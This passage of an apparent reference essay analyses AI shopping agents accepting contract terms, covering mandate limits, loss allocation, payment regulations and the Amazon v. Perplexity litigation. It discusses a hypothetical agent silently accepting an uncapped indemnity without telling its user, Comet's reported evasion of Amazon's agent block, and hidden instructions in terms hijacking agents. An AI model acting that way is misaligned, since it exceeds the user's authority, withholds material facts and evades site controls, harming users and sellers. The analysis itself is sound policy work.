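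The higher levels protect buyers when a seller breaks its promises or misstates what was agreed. In an invented case from the Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice*, a hospital's agent orders a $185,000 scanner and the manufacturer delivers a $95,000 model. The hospital wins because the manufacturer had signed a record naming the more expensive model. A fingerprint would likewise help a captioning user whose seller added an indemnity in April and claimed it had been there in March.

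The captioning user has the opposite problem, because the terms did contain the indemnity. According to an appendix to the Legal Context Protocol, the buyer at level 3 "cannot later claim no consent was given", and a signature made under the buyer's policy is within the agent's actual authority. If the policy limited only the price and the jurisdiction, its silence about the indemnity would not authorise the agent to accept such a severe promise. The seller would still argue that the agent was free to accept it, and the signature would strengthen the seller's case.

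Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, gives a larger example in the association's May 2026 podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* A manufacturer's purchasing agent makes 12,000 deals over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a broad indemnity in favour of the suppliers. On Monday the company accepts the goods and pays the invoices as usual. In McCormack's view, the company has ratified most of the deals by the time anyone notices, although no human read the terms. DeMott's account of ratification is stricter because it requires the principal to know the material facts. But a supplier with a signed copy of the terms could more easily argue that the company had known them or had chosen not to look.

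A reliable record of acceptance helps whichever side the terms favour, and sellers write most standard terms. It protects users only if it is accompanied by a record of the limits they set for the agent. The draft Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* warns that, without a policy or human review, every seller that takes signed acceptances becomes an "unbounded commitment surface".

A limit's effect also depends on where the user records it. A buyer policy is normally private, so it does not reduce the agent's apparent authority, but an AP2 checkout mandate goes to the seller, which must check it. Buyers have a reason to hide their budget, because a seller that knows it may charge the full amount. But they lose little by revealing that they refuse uncapped indemnities, so that limit belongs in the mandate.

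### The captioning purchase as a mandate

Organisations already give their staff limits of this kind. Harvard Law School's *HLS Contract Policy 2026* (2026) warns staff about contracts that would make Harvard indemnify the other party, meaning cover its losses, and states that Harvard does not do this for vendors in ordinary commercial situations. The captioning user could record a similar rule alongside the budget.

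| Limit | The user's choice | Does AP2 define it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One month of captioning, from a list of plans | Yes |
| Seller | Any of the dozen sites the agent compared | Yes |
| Price | Up to $40 | Yes |
| Number of payments | One | Yes |
| Deadline | Sunday night | Yes |
| Renewal | None | No |
| Covering the seller's losses | Only if the terms cap the total at $100 or less | No |
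| No answer on renewal or losses | Ask the user | No, although a seller can already bring the user back |

AP2 lets developers add new limits if they specify a name, a data format and an exact method of checking for each. The seller would also have to state matching facts in its signed checkout record. The captioning site would report that its plan renews at $240 a year and that customers must cover its losses without a cap. The site's software would compare these facts with the user's limits, find two violations and reject the order. The agent could then try another site or ask the user.

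The indemnity limit needs to state a dollar amount, because a rule that only required a cap would allow a cap of $1 billion. With the $100 limit, the subscription and the indemnity together could cost the user at most $129.

One weakness is that sellers would be checking their own terms. South and colleagues warn that relying on another party to enforce restrictions makes that party a critical point of failure. A seller might report that its terms contain no indemnity when the linked document includes one. But the user would then have a signed statement from the seller that contradicts those terms, which is far better evidence than the user has now. If a seller left the entry blank, the agent would ask the user about it.

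The Legal Context Protocol does not yet define fields for these facts, but sellers could add them to its file. A buyer policy may cap a contract's length or recurring charges. To prevent hidden instructions in the terms from hijacking an agent, the Legal Context Protocol advises policy software to rely on structured fields instead of prose. That is sensible security advice, but the indemnity appears only in the prose. The draft also says that approved jurisdictions, approved dispute methods and caps on commitments would catch harmful terms disguised as boilerplate. However, if the captioning terms chose New York law and a well-known arbitration provider, then at a price of $29 they would pass all three checks even though they contain an uncapped indemnity.

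Someone therefore has to turn the contract's prose into data fields. PolicyCheck's *API Documentation* describes a commercial service that does this with labels such as "binding_arbitration", which an agent can treat as a reason to stop or ask. The result depends on how accurately the service labels contracts. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests a shared library of pre-approved terms that both people and agents could understand, modelled on Creative Commons, a set of standard copyright licences. An agent could recognise a set of terms without having to interpret it each time. But sellers would have to give up some of their own clauses, and they have little reason to unless many buyers' agents refuse all other terms.

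### Duties that depend on later choices

A field can record that the seller may change the terms by giving notice, but not what the changes will be. The user could refuse all such clauses, but that would rule out many ordinary subscriptions. A more practical mandate would limit the damage by letting the agent accept them only if changes apply to the future, come with 30 days' notice and leave the user free to cancel.

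A fingerprint doesn't solve this problem either. Under the Legal Context Protocol, the version the agent accepted governs the transaction even if the seller later publishes another. But if the accepted version lets the seller replace the terms, the seller can argue that the user agreed in advance to the replacement, and the fingerprint would prove that the clause was there. Blocking the renewal helps more, since a plan that ends after a month gives the seller little time to change anything.

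Some duties also depend on words that a program cannot reduce to a number. A seller may suspend an account for "inappropriate" use or charge "reasonable" legal fees, and a court may have to decide what those words mean. Likewise, a user can cap or refuse an indemnity in the mandate, but the mandate cannot show whether this user's video is likely to lead to a claim.

### The arbitration association's interest

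The association behind this standard earns its income from disputes like those the standard would document. Level 4 of the Legal Context Protocol lists arbitration, mediation and online dispute resolution among its options, but not ordinary courts. At that level, a seller's file can name a dispute provider and link to its catalogue of services, from which agents can generate customised clauses. The example in the protocol's appendix uses the association's own commercial rules, and the hospital case ends in an arbitration award. The captioning user, who already faces an arbitration clause, therefore has reason to be cautious.

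McCormack replies that the association is only a convener. Dispute clauses are optional, anyone may use the standard for free, and the founders plan to transfer control to a neutral foundation. McCormack adds that a nonprofit with no commercial stake in the volume of transactions is a credible neutral, and that its mission includes having fewer disputes. But in the same interview, McCormack says that people should have dispute resolution clauses.

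This reply shows that the protocol does not force anyone into arbitration, but arbitration could still become the easiest option to select. A buyer that insists on level 4 may also reject a seller with no dispute clause, even though the seller's customers could go to court. The founders could reduce the concern by adding courts to the examples and letting a policy state "no compulsory arbitration" as easily as it approves a provider.

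### Tests of whether mandates work

Four Pillars, a research firm that may hold investments in some of the projects it covers, doubts that the Legal Context Protocol will spread by itself. Nothing compels sellers to adopt it, and they would bear the cost now but benefit only in an occasional dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which are behind major commerce and payment protocols, were not founding contributors and could add similar features to their own standards. Four Pillars thinks the protocol could overcome these problems if its backers prove its legal force in an actual dispute.

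Researchers could measure success by counting the checkouts that report renewals and indemnities in a form software can check, and refuse orders that break the user's limits. The number of websites that publish the file would be a poor measure, since a level 1 file can contain only a link to the existing terms. To test whether a checkout enforces the user's limits, researchers could send it a mandate that forbids renewal and an order for a plan that renews. If the order goes through, the seller is recording the limits without enforcing them.

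The most useful court case would involve a seller that received a mandate excluding uncapped indemnities, accepted the order anyway and later billed the user for legal costs. If the court held that the seller could not reasonably believe the agent had authority to accept the clause, mandates would protect users even when the software failed. A second case should involve a limit that stayed in the buyer's private policy while the agent signed the terms. If the seller won, developers would know that the seller must receive a limit before the agent signs.

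## Who should bear the loss when an agent accepts too much

Suppose the captioning agent accepted every term without telling anyone. The seller has since charged the user's card $240 for the annual plan and sent a $20,000 legal bill under the indemnity. These losses could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the seller (at least if it knew it was dealing with software), or a fund or insurer that all of them pay into. Fenwick tells developers that the division of liability among developers, platforms and users "remains unresolved".

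The agent may have caused a smaller loss than the two bills. A user who keeps captioning videos all year gets something for the $240. If the video contained a hit song, the record label could have sued the user anyway, so the agent's acceptance added only the captioning company's costs. If the user would have agreed to the indemnity after a clear explanation, the agent's silence made no difference. A court would have to guess what the user would have said, unless the user had turned down similar terms before.

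### Leaving the loss with the user

The best argument for making the user pay is that only the user knows what is in the video. If someone else always paid the legal bill, users would have less reason to keep pirated songs out of their uploads, set limits on the agent, or read its questions.

This works better for the upload than for the terms. Users can't easily tell a careful agent from a careless one. Anthropic's employees, for example, rated deals by a strong model and a weak one as almost equally fair. The expected loss on each purchase is also too small to influence which agent people choose. Suppose a provider's agents accept uncapped indemnities in a million purchases a year, and one purchase in 100,000 leads to a $20,000 bill. The ten bills total $200,000, which is only 20 cents per purchase, but each of the ten users may face a bill they cannot pay.

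It is therefore fair for the user to bear the loss of the $29 they asked the agent to spend, and the cost of any harm that comes from their own upload. It is much harder to defend making them pay for an unlimited promise that the agent read but never mentioned to them.

### What a card or bank dispute can recover

A user who sees a $240 charge will probably contact the bank before a lawyer. In November 2026, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed purchases that go beyond a shopper's instructions. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing such a purchase. The differences come from two federal regulations, both written with people who borrow cards in mind.

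Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, which it defines as transfers that another person starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

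This rule fits AI agents awkwardly, but the user loses on either reading. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the transfer. If the provider counts as the other person, the user gave it access. The user has a better argument about the renewal, because the seller starts that payment and Regulation E requires the consumer to authorise recurring debits in a signed or similarly authenticated form. The seller would reply that the agent gave that authorisation for the user. Either way, the user can stop the next recurring debit by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due.

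Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. However, use is not unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a user who hands a card to a shopping agent has arguably given it at least apparent authority. Cardholders also have two other rights. They normally have 60 days from the statement to dispute a charge for services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They can also refuse to pay the card issuer on grounds they would have against the seller, as long as they first tried to settle the matter with the seller, the purchase exceeded $50, and it took place in their home state or within 100 miles of home. The $240 renewal exceeds the $50 threshold, but the original $29 does not. A captioning company on the other side of the country may argue that the sale took place too far away.

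Neither regulation helps with the $20,000, because the user has not paid it and the bank has no payment to reverse. Refunding the $240 would not necessarily end the debt either, since the seller could still claim the $20,000 under the contract.

Banks are meanwhile trying to limit their own exposure. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep AI agents out of customer accounts, and that lawyers expect litigation over how far consumer protection law reaches. New York's financial regulator wants to maintain long-standing protections as AI use grows, according to Pizzolato's *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were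 unfair. Regulators could change the legal position in the co-worker example fairly simply by revising the official commentary to treat a purchase outside an agent's recorded limits as unauthorised.

### Making the provider pay

At the Clearing House panel, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider can fix a fault for every user at once. It can also see patterns that no single user can, such as a thousand agents accepting the same indemnity in a week. And it sells the product by promising users that they can stop paying attention to the tasks they delegate.

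In the invented example, suppose a check that spots uncapped indemnities costs $50,000 a year and prevents 80% of the bills, saving $160,000. A provider that had to pay the bills would build the check. If it didn't have to pay them, it would be spending $50,000 a year to save other people money, and it might lose customers whenever the check interrupted a purchase.

Providers can object that they do not know what users upload and that careful users would pay for reckless ones through higher fees. Large companies could pay such claims more easily than small developers. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer may have no provider to sue. These objections justify limits on the provider's liability, such as excluding harm from pirated uploads, but they do not justify exempting it entirely when its agent read a dangerous clause and did not warn the user.

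#### The provider as the user's legal agent

A user who wants money from the provider needs a legal claim, and agency law may supply one. Stanford Law School argues that software cannot be a legal agent, but the company that operates it for a customer might be. A court would probably consider how the customer deployed and configured the system and what terms the customer accepted. To assess apparent authority, it would consider industry standards and what sellers had been told about the provider's role, including any disclaimers.

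Unlike a program, a company can consent to an agent's duties and pay for breaking them. If the provider were the user's agent, it would owe the user loyalty, care and disclosure, and accepting the indemnity without telling the user could breach the duties of care and disclosure. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, someone who makes a contract for another person without power to bind them usually has to compensate the other side, unless the other side knew they lacked that power. So if the user were not bound, the captioning company could also claim its losses from the provider.

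According to Stanford Law School, some providers' terms already declare an agency relationship, while other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because an agent's duties are so demanding. That label may do little to free them from those duties, since lawyers and estate agents are often independent contractors and still owe them to their clients, and the Restatement does not treat the parties' own description as decisive. The provider's stronger defence is that it supplies a tool and never agreed to act for anyone. This is plausible for software running on the user's computer under the user's control, but less so for a service that runs on the provider's servers, holds the user's payment details and chooses the seller.

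A court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that its screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers who used it. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the case in summarizing an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Unlike the rejected applicants who sued Workday, the captioning user would be the provider's own customer and would have to get past the contract between them.

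#### Objective standards of care and financial loss

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed in 2024 that the law should treat AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". Many legal rules depend on intent, and a company could escape them if the only actor was a program without intentions. Ayres and Balkin would judge the program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and organisations behind it responsible for meeting them, so that nobody gets a lower duty of care by replacing a human with software.

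Under their approach, a court considering the captioning purchase would ask whether a reasonably careful buyer acting for someone else would have accepted unlimited liability on a $29 purchase without telling that person. The answer is probably no. The court would not have to decide whether the agent "understood" the indemnity. The approach does not by itself settle whether the user or the provider should bear the loss, because both are among the people behind the program. It seems better to hold the provider responsible for design failures and the user responsible for ignoring a clear warning.

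California has adopted a similar rule. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI itself caused the harm, as CPI explains. So neither the provider nor a user sued by someone else can blame the agent. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault.

Ordinary negligence and product liability also often fail to cover a $240 renewal or a $20,000 legal bill, because these are purely financial losses. Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to claim that developers designed agents defectively, left out safeguards or failed to warn users, and Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on such a theory. But American product liability mainly covers injury and property damage. In negligence cases, courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, especially between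 parties who have a contract and could have dealt with the risk there. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, but it also excludes purely financial losses.

There are exceptions that make someone liable for financial loss, such as giving careless information, as Air Canada's chatbot did about fares, or breaking an agent's duties. The first exception might apply if the captioning agent told its user "the terms are standard". If it said nothing, the user would probably have to rely on a duty to speak, so the Stanford argument matters more here than product liability does.

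### What the contracts say now

Providers use their terms to avoid most of this loss. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data policy, lists contractual disclaimers among the main ways providers manage the risk, along with confirmation prompts, purchase limits and logs of what the agent did. A typical disclaimer treats any transaction as a matter between the user and the merchant. Disclaimers can also cover security failures. Retail Insight Network reports Amazon's allegation that the terms of Perplexity, an AI company, allow it to collect passwords and payment data while denying liability for security breaches.

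The Future of Privacy Forum notes a suggestion that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on the user may be unconscionable. The user has a reasonable case, because the provider writes the disclaimer, the user cannot negotiate it, and it removes responsibility for the task the user is paying for. The provider would answer that a service costing $20 a month cannot insure unlimited legal bills. A court could accept that and still refuse to enforce a total exclusion, because the provider could have capped its liability at, say, $1,000 per purchase. That would cover the renewal and a small part of the indemnity.

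The Future of Privacy Forum also interprets the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's right to undo errors as covering mistakes by shopping agents, although the Act's official comment limits the right to human errors. Even under this broader interpretation, the right only lets the user cancel the purchase and gives them no claim against the provider.

The business offering an agent may use a model from one supplier and hosting from another, and contracts between these companies can divide a loss further. Frankfurt Kurnit writes that such arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a party that controlled the agent in practice. It would be sensible to let the user claim from the company whose name is on the product, and leave that company to recover from its suppliers. A user should not have to work out whether the model or the prompt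 caused the agent to skip the indemnity.

Merchants can also write terms saying that whatever a customer's agent chooses counts as the customer's own choice. Such a term adds little if only the agent accepted it, but more if the user agreed to it when opening an account with the shop, perhaps years before getting an agent. The user would then have approved the term in the ordinary way, and the shop would no longer depend on the agent's authority. Courts could still refuse to enforce the most surprising results.

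### Putting the loss on a seller that knew

The seller can cap the indemnity for every customer at once or require a person to confirm it. If the seller knows that software is making the purchase, it has good reason to suspect no human has seen the clause. On this view, the captioning company could keep the $29 but could not collect the $20,000 unless the user had personally accepted the clause. It could keep the $240 for the renewal only if it had shown that amount to a person before charging it.

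This would usually be the cheapest solution, because nobody has to pay the legal bill on the user's behalf. The captioning company bears a cost it would have had without the clause. It would probably add a few cents to its prices or ask uploaders to confirm that they own their music. Asking for confirmation might prevent more claims than any indemnity.

The rule's weakness is that a seller loses rights only if it knew its customer was an agent, which gives it a reason not to find out. Sellers that do find out might block agents. A provider can also let its agent hide what it is, and the user then loses the protection because of the provider's choice. The rule would work best if agents had to identify themselves and sellers that ignored the signal were treated as knowing. The main lawsuit about shopping agents began with a dispute over such a signal.

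### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant, in 2025. When a user asks the assistant to shop on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Comet did not send Amazon a label showing that an AI agent was active, which Amazon could have used to block it. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) stated that its terms require agents to act openly and that Perplexity had evaded a block within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly evaded the block.

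Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that on 9 March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser's AI agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, so the user's permission was not enough. Successive stays kept the order from taking effect while Perplexity appealed.

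On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on these facts the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers liable for helping to commit a crime.

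The court did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a site's refusal, because it found that Perplexity had not entered the site. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and whether a provider with more control over its agent would count as entering the site. In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service.

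The ruling therefore helps the provider by treating the user as the one who acts. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes it as better precedent than the order it replaced. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He also expects courts to look closely at what providers do behind the scenes, and to treat them as the legally relevant actor once they cross a line that has not yet been defined. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports a related complaint from an industry group that supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. The group argues that the decision leaves unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's acts.

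The appeals court turned Amazon down again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, having just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

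The hacking law covers only entering a site, not accepting its terms, so it doesn't decide who pays for a bad purchase. But if the captioning site also banned agents, the user might owe the $20,000 and be in breach of contract for sending the agent at all. The provider, which designed the agent not to announce itself, would have no contract with the site.

Suing individual shoppers would be expensive and unpopular, so sites are more likely to close accounts or pursue providers. That pressure could lead providers to improve their agents. Fenwick warns developers that a site that cannot bind the user may remove the agent or hold the developer liable, and advises them to build agents that pause and show users the terms, or at least log the terms and show them afterwards. A provider might follow this advice to keep its access to shops, even if no user ever sued it.

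### Sharing or insuring the loss

A shared scheme would suit losses that are rare, large and hard to blame on one party. If the provider in the example collected 20 cents per purchase, it could pay all ten legal bills. The unlucky users would not need to prove that the provider was their legal agent or that the indemnity was unconscionable.

The nearest existing model in the sources on shopping agents is the "merchant of record". Stanford Law School describes how some payment companies take on part of the liability for products others make and sell, and suggests that a third party could similarly become the customer's legal agent. Such a company might review the captioning terms, accept them in its own name and sell the user a month of captions with no indemnity. The captioning company would then have a business customer with money, and the user would have a simple contract.

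An uncapped promise is difficult to insure because nobody can calculate the largest possible claim. An insurer would probably cap its cover or refuse to cover such terms, and either would push agents to avoid them. Errors by AI agents are also more likely to occur together than those of human assistants. A faulty update could make every agent from one provider accept the same indemnity over a weekend, so a fund that expected ten claims a year might receive ten thousand.

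Insurance also weakens the incentive to be careful if everyone pays the same premium. The table applies each rule to the provider that has $200,000 in annual bills and could prevent 80% of them with a check costing $50,000.

| Who bears the loss | What the provider saves by adding the check | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Nothing directly | The agent accepts the clause, unless bad publicity or shops' demands change that |
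| The provider | $160,000 | The agent refuses or asks |
| A seller that knew | Nothing directly | The seller caps the clause, asks for personal confirmation or blocks agents |
| An insured pool with equal fees | Almost nothing | The agent accepts the clause and victims receive compensation |
| An insured pool with fees based on each provider's record | Up to $160,000 | Similar to making the provider pay, with less risk of bankruptcy |

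Making the provider pay can backfire if the user's approval shifts the whole loss back to the user. The provider would then limit its liability by asking about everything, and users would approve an indemnity along with forty harmless clauses. A better rule would release the provider only if it had told the user which term was unusual and how much that term was likely to cost. The provider should face no penalty beyond lost customers when its agent refuses too readily, because a missed purchase rarely costs as much as an unlimited promise.

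For the captioning purchase, the most convincing order puts the loss on the seller first. A captioning company that knew it was dealing with software should not collect under an uncapped indemnity that no person saw. If a court enforces the clause anyway, the provider should pay for its agent's failure to mention it, up to a reasonable cap and backed by insurance. The user should pay the $29 and any loss from uploading someone else's music. No court has yet adopted this order, and the provider would owe its share only if its disclaimer did not hold.

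### Claims and rulings that would settle the dispute

The figures above are invented because nobody has published a count of such losses. Researchers first need to learn which terms cause most of them. If one in a hundred of the same million purchases led to an unwanted $240 renewal, users would lose $2.4 million, twelve times as much as from the ten legal bills. Refund rights and changes to the payment regulations would then help far more people than insurance against indemnities. If a few huge bills made up most of the losses instead, courts and insurers would matter more.

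Banks already record why customers dispute payments, and could add a category for purchases outside an agent's instructions. Providers could report how often their agents accept renewals and indemnities, whether they told the user first, and how much sellers later demanded. Comparing providers would show whether those that compensate users have fewer losses or just ask more questions. The data would have to include purchases that went well, since complaints alone would overstate the risk.

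Three court rulings would help clarify who should bear the loss. The first would come from a user suing a provider whose agent silently accepted a term, and would settle whether the provider was the user's legal agent and whether its disclaimer held. The second would come from a payment dispute in which the agent exceeded a recorded limit, and would settle whether Regulation E's co-worker example applies to software. The third could come from Amazon's amended complaint, if the court decides whether the provider or the account holder is responsible for breaking a site's rules on agents.

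The first case may take the longest to arrive. A user who loses $240 has little reason to sue, and one with a $20,000 bill may find that the provider's terms require private arbitration. An award there would settle that user's claim but would not establish who should pay in other cases.

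## Which obligations an agent should accept, ask about or refuse

An agent at a checkout has to act before any court settles who pays when an agent accepts a bad term. It would buy almost nothing if it refused every uncertain term, and the user would stop reading its questions if it asked about every term. Since the 1980s, economists have worked on the similar problem of how to make commitments when nobody can write down everything that might happen.

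### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things, but earlier economic theory assumed that they covered every possible event. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart took up this problem in 1983, and Hart later developed their answer with John Moore. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) asks who has the right to decide "about the missing things".

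In Hart's example, a power plant locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The contract fixes quantity, quality and price, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter because high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because transporting coal from anywhere else would cost the plant too much. Economists call this hold-up. The plant's owner could not have predicted the trouble with ash, but could have predicted that the mine would one day have this power. The owner could have bought the mine, or built the plant at an equal distance from several mines.

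The clause allowing changes by notice in the captioning contract gives the seller the same kind of power. Before accepting it, the agent can check how hard it would be for the user to leave. Leaving is easy for a user who pays for one month and keeps copies of the files, but not for one whose ten years of captioned videos exist only on that site. Adel's *Adaptive Contracting and the Unilateral Modification Clause* examines a case that affected businesses, the "Runtime Fee" that Unity, a maker of software tools, introduced through its licence agreement. A developer halfway through a project built with Unity's tools is in much the same position as the power plant.

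Giving one side all the control also has drawbacks. If the plant buys the mine, the mine's manager has less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner can take part of the gain. Some contracts therefore move control when circumstances change. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's study of start-up investments, in which the investor often took control if earnings fell below a set level, while the founder kept more control as the company did better. Similarly, a user could let an agent decide on terms whose possible cost stays within the user's limits, and keep the decision on any term that goes beyond them.

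### The gaps in the user's instruction

The captioning user's request is incomplete too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the goals people give AI systems have gaps for many of the same reasons that contracts do. People cannot think of everything, spelling out every case takes effort, and some wishes are hard to state precisely. People may also leave a gap on purpose, planning to fill it when they know more.

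"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows an example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its instructions gave it no reason to avoid the vase. A human mover would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it. The mover knows that courts, employers and ordinary manners add reasonable duties that the contract leaves out, such as not breaking things, but not unreasonable ones, such as finishing the job after the employer has locked the mover out.

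The instruction "Buy captions for under $40" has no term about indemnities, just as the mover's contract had no term about vases. A sensible person would understand that the errand did not include a promise to pay a company's legal bills without limit. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think developers can solve the problem by building a fixed set of values into the agent. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter. Likewise, a film studio with insurance and a legal department might accept an indemnity that a private user should avoid. A rule for agents therefore has to be a default that the user can change.

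The way developers reward agents can make the gap worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research by Holmström and Milgrom on jobs in which employers can measure only some of the work. Teachers paid by test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. If a developer scores a shopping agent only on price and completed purchases, the agent may learn to neglect the terms because they don't affect its score. The developer might get better results by rewarding low prices less.

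### The value of deciding later

An agent can often avoid having to predict the future by keeping the user's choices open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for environmental decisions. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model as a choice, over two periods, between preserving and developing a piece of land. Land developed in the first period stays developed, but an owner who preserves it can still choose in the second, when they know more about the benefits of each use.

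The captioning user faces a small version of this choice. Suppose the user is equally likely to need captions for only one month or for that month and a year more. Prepaying for the annual plan costs $240 either way. Paying $29 now and deciding later costs $29 in the first case and $29 + $240 = $269 in the second, so the average is:

0.5 × $29 + 0.5 × $269 = $149

Deciding later saves $91 on average, although a user who turns out to need the full year pays $29 more in total and gets one extra month for it. Prepaying is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the full year is above about 88%.

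Fisher also isolates the part of the gain that comes from learning. Let A and B be the net benefits of the two later choices, and let E stand for the average over everything the user might learn. The option value is then:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

The value of the option to wait is the average result if the user learns first and then picks the better choice, minus the best average result if the user has to pick in advance. It can never be negative. Suppose a further year of captions is worth $400 to a user who needs it and nothing to one who doesn't, and the two cases are equally likely. Buying the $240 plan in advance brings a net gain of $160 or a loss of $240, which averages to a loss of $40, so a user who had to decide in advance would not buy it and would gain nothing. A user who waits gains $160 half of the time and nothing the other half, which makes the option worth $80 on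 average.

Waiting is useful only if the user will learn something and can still act on it. The OECD's account of the value of waiting also makes the opportunity to learn a condition. A month of captioning will show the user whether they need more, but they would learn almost nothing about future disputes by waiting a week to accept an arbitration clause. The indemnity needs no delay either, because the user already knows what is in the video and the agent only has to ask.

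Automatic renewal makes the option to cancel less valuable because the user has to remember to use it. If users who no longer need captions forget to cancel 30% of the time, the average cost of deciding later rises from $149 to $185. An agent can prevent this increase by turning off automatic renewal on the first day.

### When a question is worth the user's attention

The renewal has no benefit for the user who wants captions for one weekend. With a 30% chance of forgetting to cancel it, the user's expected loss is $72, far more than the $1 or so of attention that a question might take. Even a 0.5% chance would mean an expected loss of $1.20.

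*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a method for language models. The model lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. For every question it could ask, it considers the possible answers and calculates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It asks the question with the largest gain if that gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

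The method compares asking the user with the best the agent could do without asking. If the user wants the captioning service only for a weekend and the site has a working cancel button, the agent can turn off the renewal itself, so asking adds nothing. If the site accepts cancellations only by telephone, asking may save the user the full $72.

The agent cannot make the same comparison for the uncapped indemnity, because nothing at the checkout shows how likely a bill is or how large it would be. If one purchase in 100,000 leads to a $20,000 bill, the expected loss is 20 cents, and a question that costs $1 to ask is a waste. If one in 1,000 leads to a $200,000 bill, the expected loss is $200, and the agent should probably leave the site.

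Models may also overestimate the value of their own questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. They scored the burden on the user by counting questions and adding a penalty for any that were hard to read or not worth asking. Their adaptation of Dong and colleagues' method produced a slightly higher burden than letting models ask freely (30.7 against 29.5 on a 100-point scale) and slightly lower task scores. Simply limiting models to between one and three questions cut the burden by 36% to 73%, depending on the limit, while models kept 86% to 94% of their task scores.

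A limit on questions suits shopping preferences but could be dangerous for contract terms. In these tests, an agent that had used up its questions carried on without an answer. That is reasonable when choosing the colour of a shirt, but an agent should not accept an unlimited indemnity because it used up its questions on colours and delivery dates. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that a shop's policy required, and a developer could exempt open-ended obligations in the same way.

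### A candidate rule

The following rule is this reference's own proposal. It is neither law nor any developer's policy.

1. Accept a term if the agent can put a ceiling on its cost, the ceiling fits the user's limits, and buyers would expect such a term in a purchase of this kind.
2. If a term falls outside those limits, remove it or look for another seller, and ask the user if neither works.
3. Decline if the term is open-ended and nobody can answer in time.

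An agent should look for another seller before asking the user, because searching takes none of the user's attention. If it asks and gets no answer, it should not accept a duty with no upper limit or exceed a money limit. The user can allow some leeway on a money limit in advance, such as "up to $50 if you have to", but no dollar amount can cover an unlimited duty.

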